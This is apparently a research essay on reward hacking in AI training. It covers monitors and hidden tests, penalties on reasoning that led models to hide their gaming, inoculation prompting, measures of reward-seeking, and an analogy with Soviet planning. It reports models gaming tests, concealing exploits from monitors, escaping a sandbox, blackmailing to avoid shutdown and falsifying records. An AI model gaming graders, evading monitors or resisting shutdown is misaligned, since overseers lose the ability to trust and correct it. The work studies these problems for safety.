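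The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. Training penalises any behaviour that matches. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new exploits in recent attempts, especially attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds exploits that recur to the list.

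The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The third row adds the first two together.

| Result (% of attempts) | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a listed exploit | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a listed exploit | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Triggered the monitor, passed or not | 37.8 | 1.3 |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, even though passes without a listed exploit rose by 20. The monitor also prevented a late decline in these passes. Without it, they could fall sharply during training even as the total pass rate kept rising.

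This is some of the strongest published evidence that patching during training can work, but the same monitor that shaped the training also counted the exploits. It counts any exploit missing from its list as an honest pass. It can also overstate gaming by the unmonitored model, because it counts an attempt as gaming even if the model opened a forbidden page but then fixed the bug by itself. Both problems could make the improvement look larger than it was.

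For web design tasks, the team changed what the grader could observe. Graders that judged code and static screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so models learned to write longer code. A new grader plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, carries them out in a real browser, and judges recordings of the result along with the code. In training with this grader, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The patch removed one exploit without an obvious drawback, but a model could still learn to build pages where only the features the grader tries work properly.

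Developers can also remove faulty tasks. Some of the Qwen team's tests checked for things that were not in the instructions, or required a spelling mistake from the original code. Gaming may be the only way to pass such a test. The team used an AI judge to filter out these tasks. After training on the rest, the model scored higher on two benchmarks and about the same on a third. These scores did not measure gaming, so they show only that the filter did not harm the model's work. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing gaming becomes harder as models advance.

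### Patches that change what models write

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of gaming. In one small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to gaming became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with gaming became 26 percent more common. The share of gaming that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

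Out of 100 cases of gaming at the start, about 11 would be unmentioned. If the 26 percent increase applies to gaming as a whole, there would be 126 cases at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned gaming would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed gaming would have fallen just from 89 cases to 80. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

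In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, language about gaming stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the rise in gaming, because gaming often increases when training continues on a flawed reward. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

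Instructions against gaming can also make it harder to see. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports training runs with four small models, in which almost all the solutions that passed were exploits. Most of them manipulated the exit code, the signal that tells the grader whether a program has run successfully. Prompts that discouraged gaming delayed it and reduced it modestly. They had a much larger effect on the written reasoning of some models:

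| Model | Gaming openly acknowledged, neutral prompt (%) | Gaming openly acknowledged, prompt against gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 88.6 |

The differences between models are as striking as the effect of the prompt. The larger Qwen model hid its gaming even with a neutral prompt, while Gemma usually acknowledged its own with either prompt. A developer therefore cannot assume that monitoring written reasoning will work equally well on another model.

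Instructions did little to stop gaming in an earlier test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Rogero, the gaming rate was 80 percent both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It fell to 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, but rose to 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. If METR made only a few dozen attempts with each prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

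### Changes between models

Companies also test each new model for misbehaviour, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1. But an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

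Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it couldn't look anything up. It gave more correct answers, which would look like an improvement if only those were counted, but it also gave more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The model was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning, so the absence of misbehavior in that reasoning is less reassuring.

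Differences between models are difficult to trace to a particular patch, because companies change the data, the training method and often the model size at the same time. Better models can also find exploits that nobody had thought to test for. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, lists two that had not been seen in models before Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of how much it could speed up a training program, the model moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data.

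### Tests that the model cannot see

A monitor can count only the gaming it recognises. Hidden tests judge the result instead, whatever method produced it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers measured gaming as:

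gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines. Solution size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks were also hard to do properly.

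In one task, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search software selected by visible score, so it chose the table.

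Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information needed for complex queries. Much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores reflects unfinished or badly designed work that the visible tests could not detect, though Zhao and colleagues count all of it as reward hacking.

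The researchers also tried patching the metric by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. They conclude that better tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do so. When the combinations are too difficult, extra tests can lead the agent to make conflicting fixes. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably reduce the gap either.

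Hidden tests are useful only while they stay hidden. Rogero reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. OpenAI has published a model's reasoning in which it considers whether hidden tests might run after it submits its answer. A model that expects such tests may behave better than it would without them. Hidden tests can also miss gaming that produces a correct result, such as copying the fix from GitHub. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, EvilGenie, on which AI judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did.

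### Impossible tasks, harder tasks and real work

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes it easier to distinguish gaming from poor work. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model cannot both follow the instructions and pass. A pass therefore indicates gaming, unless the model concluded that the tests were right and the instructions wrong. The pass rate shows what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, but not how often it games ordinary tasks.

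Difficulty also affects gaming on tasks that have an honest solution. As noted earlier, some models game only the harder versions of a task, a finding that comes from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). A developer who patches a metric and retests at the original difficulty could therefore mistake a temporary improvement for a lasting one. According to Zhao and colleagues, Thaman also found that reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. In 72 percent of gaming episodes, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the exploit, so a monitor that relied only on such rationales would miss the other 28 percent.

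Records of a model's work can show how it got its answer. Rogero describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding software, reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful attempts. This made the benchmark score an unreliable measure of programming skill, but it is weak evidence of how the model does everyday work, where a published solution usually does not exist.

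Transluce, a research organisation, instead searched records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that it found high rates of both, and that nearly 2 percent of cases were flagrant or highly consequential. This evidence bears more directly on whether gaming harms users, but the count still depends on what the reviewer recognises. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of only 63 percent on TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records covering 54 kinds of gaming.

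User complaints are an even less complete guide, because a user who has not noticed a shortcut has no reason to complain about it. The Qwen team classified 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Of the users' messages after the opening requests, 76.6 percent were neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. *The Verification Horizon* nevertheless calls users the most faithful judges of whether a model has done what they wanted, and training on their feedback improved the model on five internal benchmarks.

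### Why studies disagree about abler models

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game less. If they did, developers could expect some of the problem to disappear without further patches. Rogero notes that Cursor found that more capable models gamed more, except among GPT models, while *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model evaluated with the same setup.

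Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose a weaker model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and finds an exploit for one in ten of the rest. An abler model solves 80 honestly and finds an exploit for half of the rest:

| | Weaker model | Abler model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed honestly | 40 | 80 |
| Tasks passed by gaming | 6 | 10 |
| Gaming as a share of all tasks | 6% | 10% |
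| Gaming as a share of passes | 13% | 11% |
| Gaming as a share of tasks not solved honestly | 10% | 50% |

The stronger model games a larger share of all tasks, but gaming accounts for a slightly smaller share of its passes. If the tasks were easier, it could also game a smaller share of all tasks. For example, if the weaker model could solve 60 tasks honestly and the stronger one 95, the weaker model would game 4 tasks on average and the stronger one 2.5. Neither model can pass impossible tasks honestly, so the gaming rate on those tasks is close to the measure in the last row, where the stronger model does far worse.

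SpecBench also differs in that its gap includes badly integrated code. More capable models are better at making the parts of a large program work together, so their gap can shrink even if they use deliberate exploits just as often. The exceptions for GPT and Claude models suggest that a company's training methods matter as well as a model's capability. More capable models may also be better at hiding their gaming from a reviewer, which could bias the comparison.

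### The case for graders that keep improving

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. The team argues that people struggle to say exactly what they want, and often notice that they left something out only when they see a result that lacks it. Training then rewards outputs that exploit the gaps in the grader, and a stronger model finds more of those gaps.

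According to the team, a good grader must be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user really wants, and be hard to fool. Existing graders generally meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what users want. AI judges also work at scale and can assess more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts can judge what users want and are hard to fool, but they cannot review enough work. The team therefore wants developers to keep rebuilding the whole system of tests, judges and monitors as the model improves.

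The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem offers little support for the team's conclusion, because a grader does not have to handle every possible program. It can reject any program it cannot check, or require the model to submit a proof that the program is correct. A fixed grader may therefore last much longer for tasks with an exact criterion of success than for web design or open-ended software projects.

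The experiments give better support, since they show specific graders becoming less useful as a model improved, then useful again after a repair. But they cover a limited period of training, and the repairs depend on a reviewer that can recognise new exploits. If the model began using exploits the reviewer couldn't recognise, the list of known exploits would stop growing and the measured gaming rate would stay low. Developers could check for this by running new hidden tests at each stage and having people inspect a random sample of attempts the monitor had passed, without using either result to train or select the model.

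## Can training remove the tendency to game?

A patch changes the model as well as the metric, because training continues under the new rules. Suppose a coding model learns to mark failing tests as "skip", and developers then penalise this. The model might learn to fix the code, just to stop skipping tests, or to work out what the grader penalises and adapt to that. Any of these lessons can produce good scores during training, but they lead to different behaviour when the tasks or the grader change. When Beigi, Jin and Huang brought back their flawed tests, gaming quickly returned, which shows that a period of honest work does not prove that the model has learned to be honest.

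### How gaming spreads to other misconduct

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about other things.

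In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that gaming can spread in the same way. Models that had learned to game their rewards also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. The researchers then gave a model ordinary safety training based on human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model still misbehaved afterward, but only in some contexts.

One reason for the spread may be that bad traits often appear in the same answers as gaming. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

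change in a trait's share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Twenty game the tests, and all of these earn a reward of 1. Of the 80 honest answers, 20 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Ten of the gaming answers and four of the honest ones show disregard for the user's wishes, which is 14 percent of all answers. One of those four honest answers is rewarded. The average reward is 0.4, and the covariance between reward and disregard is 0.11 − 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.054. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward, the share showing disregard rises by 0.054 / 0.4 = 0.135, from 14 to 27.5 percent, although the grader doesn't measure disregard. If a patch removed the reward from all gaming answers, only one of the 20 rewarded answers would show disregard, and the share would fall to 5 percent.

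In a small simulation in the paper, traits correlated with high reward became more common and traits correlated with low reward became rarer, even though the reward function stayed the same. But the equation tracks only behaviour on the training tasks, so it cannot by itself explain why a coding model would give bad medical advice. One interpretation is that training changes the model's general representation of the character it is playing, from a helpful assistant to a malicious one.

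### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

If the spread depends on what gaming implies about the assistant's character, developers might prevent it by changing that implication. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as a statement that gaming is allowed on these coding tasks. They remove the instruction before people use the model. An assistant that games the tests with permission is still acting within its instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest in general.

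Unlike a patch, the technique keeps rewarding the exploit, so the model still learns it, but the damage is supposed to stay within the tasks where the model had permission to use it. By the same reasoning, a ban that the grader does not enforce could do harm, because the model is then rewarded for disobeying.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company has used it to train models for release. In a smaller experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When trained without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to questions in a particular format. They then trained ten copies with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".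 When tested without that instruction, four copies never gave the name and three did so in at most 1 percent of answers.

When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to almost 100 percent, far above the rate without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back in many answers. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave the name, while others gave it 90 percent of the time. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it brought the behaviour back.

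The same paper tested other common remedies on models trained to write insecure code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with security:

| Remedy | Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Prompt resembling the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in 10 percent harmless chats | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Mix in 10 percent harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
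| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Have users request the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

The prompts that triggered the misconduct were innocuous, and in the first three rows they only asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who tested only with the ordinary questions would have thought that every remedy had worked. Later training on harmless chats came closest to removing the misconduct, which left a very low rate even with the cue.

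These experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, while Anthropic's method reinforces a model's own attempts, including its written reasoning. The difference seems to matter. After training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did much better when trained on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

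Developers can look for these hidden triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it produces internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. Similarity in internal activity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording. However, changing the inoculation prompt's wording does not reliably remove the triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built the inoculation around an invented word, but prompts containing the word still increased misconduct. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often did too.

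### Does the model serve the user or the grader?

A model that does what users want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model need not game the grader, because honest work may be the best way to earn a high score from a good grader. A model can also game without seeking reward, for instance by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

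The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences. They continued training the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described those preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers could not rely on a prompt to describe the preferences, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose the answer that looks good.

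They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

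If 90 percent of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 10 percent of the second copy's do, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure always matched the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred them to the grader, though that model had learned its role least well. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to game its tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original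 model.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

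The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty (%) | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
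| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators. The 9 percent figure is as important for patching as the 87 percent, because it suggests that a reward-seeking model responds very well to a patch if it has information about the patch and predicts that the grader will apply it. The developer would see misconduct almost disappear, but the model would have learned only that this grader now rewards honesty, so it may behave differently where it predicts another grader or none. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more training tasks may not help, because a reward-seeker will score as well as a model that shares the developer's aims if it correctly predicts what the grader rewards.

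The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had a different kind or amount of training from o3, or it may have absorbed the invented documents less well. Even in o3, the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the o3 versions tested were not the one OpenAI released.

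Other evidence suggests that models keep track of their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number. The request came with a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and o3 answered 4. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easier-to-game environments from harder ones. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

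### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit that exploits one grader is useless with most others, but a model that can work out what each grader rewards can score well across environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that spreading the same amount of compute over more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

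Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts, and every environment has a flaw that a model can exploit. Honest work has a weight of 1. Each environment has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 0.01, while reward-seeking starts at 0.0001. A strategy's weight rises by 1 percent each time it beats honest work.

| Environments | Attempts in each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reward-seeking |
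|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 210 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.027 | 2.1 |

With one environment, the trick easily beats reward-seeking because it was more common at the start. When the 1,000 attempts are split across ten environments, each trick gains from only 100 of them, while reward-seeking still gains from all 1,000. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also comes to dominate if the environments are varied enough, even when it starts out rarer.

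The result depends on the flaws as well as the variety. If developers repair nine of the ten graders before training, reward-seeking gains an advantage in only 100 attempts and ends with a weight of 0.00027. If they repair all ten after training, reward-seeking keeps its weight of 2.1, because it now earns exactly as much as honest work, so further training doesn't select against it. In this example, patching prevents reward-seeking if done early but doesn't remove it later. Real training could still remove it if, for example, reasoning about the grader took effort or led to mistakes.

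Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do very well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to game a task during training, could make them less likely, because a model that wants to follow instructions can then get nearly as much reward as one that seeks it.

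### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Varied training can also help a model learn good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Anthropic's models faced fictional dilemmas at work and could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They concluded that Claude 4 sometimes did such things mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with no tasks in which the model used tools and acted on its own.

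They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This is the equivalent of patching the known exploit. They also tried a much smaller set of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice:

| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misconduct in the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 | 15 |
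| Similar dilemmas, assistant also explains its values | 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

Training on good behaviour alone made little difference. The explanations mattered much more, and the quality of the writing mattered too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why, misconduct in the tests rose to 19 percent.

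Training on the advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained this way did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, even though its training included nothing like the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

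In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used environments meant to teach harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game in environments that encourage it.

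These results do not contradict the prediction about reward-seeking, because variety strengthens whatever the examples have in common. The advice chats all involve ethical reasoning, while the coding tasks with flawed graders all reward the model for satisfying the grader. A developer can therefore add good examples to one part of training while another part teaches the opposite.

### Good character needs a measure too

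Developers who train for character still have to decide which answers show it. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training to choose good responses to the dilemmas. This worked even worse than having an AI judge remove responses in which the assistant misbehaved. They think the reward model, like Claude, had not learned what good behaviour looked like in those situations.

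Reinforcement learning for character raises the problem more directly, because it rewards the model for appearing honest or open to correction. It can still help. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded such traits in realistic scenarios. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B improved on tests from other domains and resisted prompts meant to give it a bad character. The gains were much smaller in other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. A reward-seeking model could also do well on tests like these by giving the answers it expected to be rewarded.

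Like any other independent measure, tests of character therefore stay informative only while developers keep them out of training. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic could no longer use a low blackmail rate to predict how the model would behave elsewhere. The grader gap would become uninformative in the same way if developers trained models to reduce it.

Training for character cannot replace patching while flawed graders keep rewarding gaming. It is mainly useful in situations that no patch covers, where a model that has learned why gaming is wrong might behave well without a grader. The advice experiment makes this plausible for blackmail and sabotage, but it did not test whether a model would avoid a rewarded exploit throughout a long training run.

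## How well does the Soviet case predict what happens in AI training?

Writers on AI often use Soviet factories to explain gaming. *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, tells the story of a factory whose target was a number of shoes, so it made tiny ones. *Reward Hacking at the 1937 World’s Fair* (2026) goes further and treats the grand pavilions that authoritarian states built in Paris as reward hacking. A reader replied that it was hard to point to a reward that the builders had pushed up. Success indicators pass that test, because managers' bonuses and careers depended on them. But the rest of the comparison is uneven:

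| Feature | Soviet industry | AI training | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Tonnes, sales or net output stood in for useful goods | Test results or ratings stand in for good work | Closely |
| Knowledge | Managers knew their factories' real capacity and costs | Models produce more work than people can check | Partly, since developers can record what a model does |
| Patches | Planners changed the unit but not the scarcity behind the gaming | Developers often ban only the visible form of an exploit | Closely, though some AI patches improve what the grader can observe |
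| Overseers' interests | Ministries looked good when their factories met the plan | High scores help developers sell models | Partly, since AI customers can go elsewhere |
| Motives | Managers wanted money, promotion and a safety margin | Training shapes what a model pursues | Poorly |
| Experiments | Planners could not rerun a five-year plan | Developers can restart training from a saved copy | No, developers are better off |
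| Search | A manager could try a few methods a year | A model can make thousands of attempts a day | No, developers are worse off |
| Ability | Managers' skills changed slowly | New models are usually more capable | No, developers are worse off |

Developers have more reason to remove gaming that customers would notice than to look for gaming that customers cannot see. Penalties can also weaken oversight. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor that gains by catching errors but uses resources on each check. Heavier penalties deter misconduct, which leaves the auditor with less reason to look for it. The paper proposes adjusting the rewards of both the AI model and its auditor throughout training.

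### A reward as an incomplete contract

Nobody can write an employment contract that states what the worker receives for every action in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and some of what they care about is too difficult or takes too much work to express as a reward.

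On this view, a patch can be part of the plan rather than a sign of failure. People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the AI counterpart "planned iteration on rewards". This approach makes sense if little harm can happen before the next revision and the developer will know more by then. Soviet planners revised their targets every year, but much of their information came from the factories whose targets they were setting.

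Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and calculate where a reward will distort behaviour. For each attribute of the work they compute an index:

index = λ × (reward weight / true weight) + (1 − λ)

λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims, which the model may partly have absorbed. Attributes with a high index attract too much effort, and those with a low index too little. Take an assistant that people rate, with these invented weights:

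| Attribute | True weight | Reward weight | Index if λ = 0.8 | Index if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pleasing the user | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Long-term effects | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The assistant will flatter users and neglect the long-term effects of its advice. Training that lowers λ reduces all three distortions, including the one that nobody measures. Developers can estimate the reward weights by probing the reward model, whereas planners had to guess how a new indicator would affect each factory. But estimating λ requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation, and a model that detects the evaluation could make the comparison unreliable.

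Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But they prove only that, as long as λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out, the model's work falls short of the best it could do with the same resources. They compare each result with that ideal, not with the result before the last patch, so every patch could still improve the work.

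Wang and Huang also argue that tools make evaluation harder because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair matters, 5 tools give at least 15 attributes to check (5 tools plus 10 pairs), and 20 tools give at least 210 (20 plus 190). A developer who can check three attributes per tool covers all 15 with 5 tools, but only 60 of the 210 with 20. They argue that one overall score couldn't cover everything, because a single number gives feedback in only one dimension. But one score can protect many attributes if a failure in any of them fails the whole. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs returns a single verdict, and it accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

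### What developers can do that planners could not

Historians cannot separate the effects of the 1965 indicators from those of that year's other reforms. A developer can measure the effect of a patch by copying the model just before it, training one copy with the patch and another without it, and comparing them. Beigi, Jin and Huang did this and showed that closing two exploits had mainly moved their model to the third.

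Developers can also test the same model in thousands of situations, including tasks that it cannot complete honestly. If they do not train it on these tests or save its memories of them, earlier tests cannot affect how it behaves in later ones. A Soviet manager, by contrast, remembered the last inspection and knew when the next was likely.

Developers' greatest advantage over Soviet planners is that they can change the agent itself. Planners had to pay managers to act against interests they already had. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so the two could in principle have the same goal. But once training has begun with a flawed reward, their goals can conflict.

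This power also creates uncertainty. Kushnirsky could predict in 1981 that net output targets would favour labour-intensive goods because he knew what managers wanted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that developers "cannot be sure" what their systems are optimising. They therefore advise economists not to reuse models of human behaviour for AI agents with only the label changed. They think researchers still know too little about whether language models have stable preferences and beliefs.

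### A faster and more capable agent

Soviet exploits spread slowly, by word of mouth or when a manager changed jobs. Every copy of a trained model starts with whatever skill at exploiting rules it learned in training, and that skill can carry over to new rules. In a further experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the researchers trained a model only on historical regulations. Its best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes in unfamiliar rule systems than models trained directly on those systems.

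The economist Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers find the cause of a crash, fix it and wait for the next problem. *Nicholas Decker in Hell* replies with a story in which demons enslave Decker and beat him for each mistake. He behaves well while the demons are stronger than him, so they learn little about what he will do once they aren't. The essay places AI systems somewhere between aeroplanes and people.

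Its main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 copies set up a shared message board, found that some of the tasks were impossible and worked out how to generate the answer codes without solving them. Two copies then read the paper describing the test and warned the others that the scorer would check how they had obtained their codes. Some copies then falsified their records. OpenAI had never built that check, so the description of a patch was enough to move the gaming into the records. Yet the copies made little effort to hide from people, so they were anticipating the scorer much more closely than they were anticipating their human overseers.

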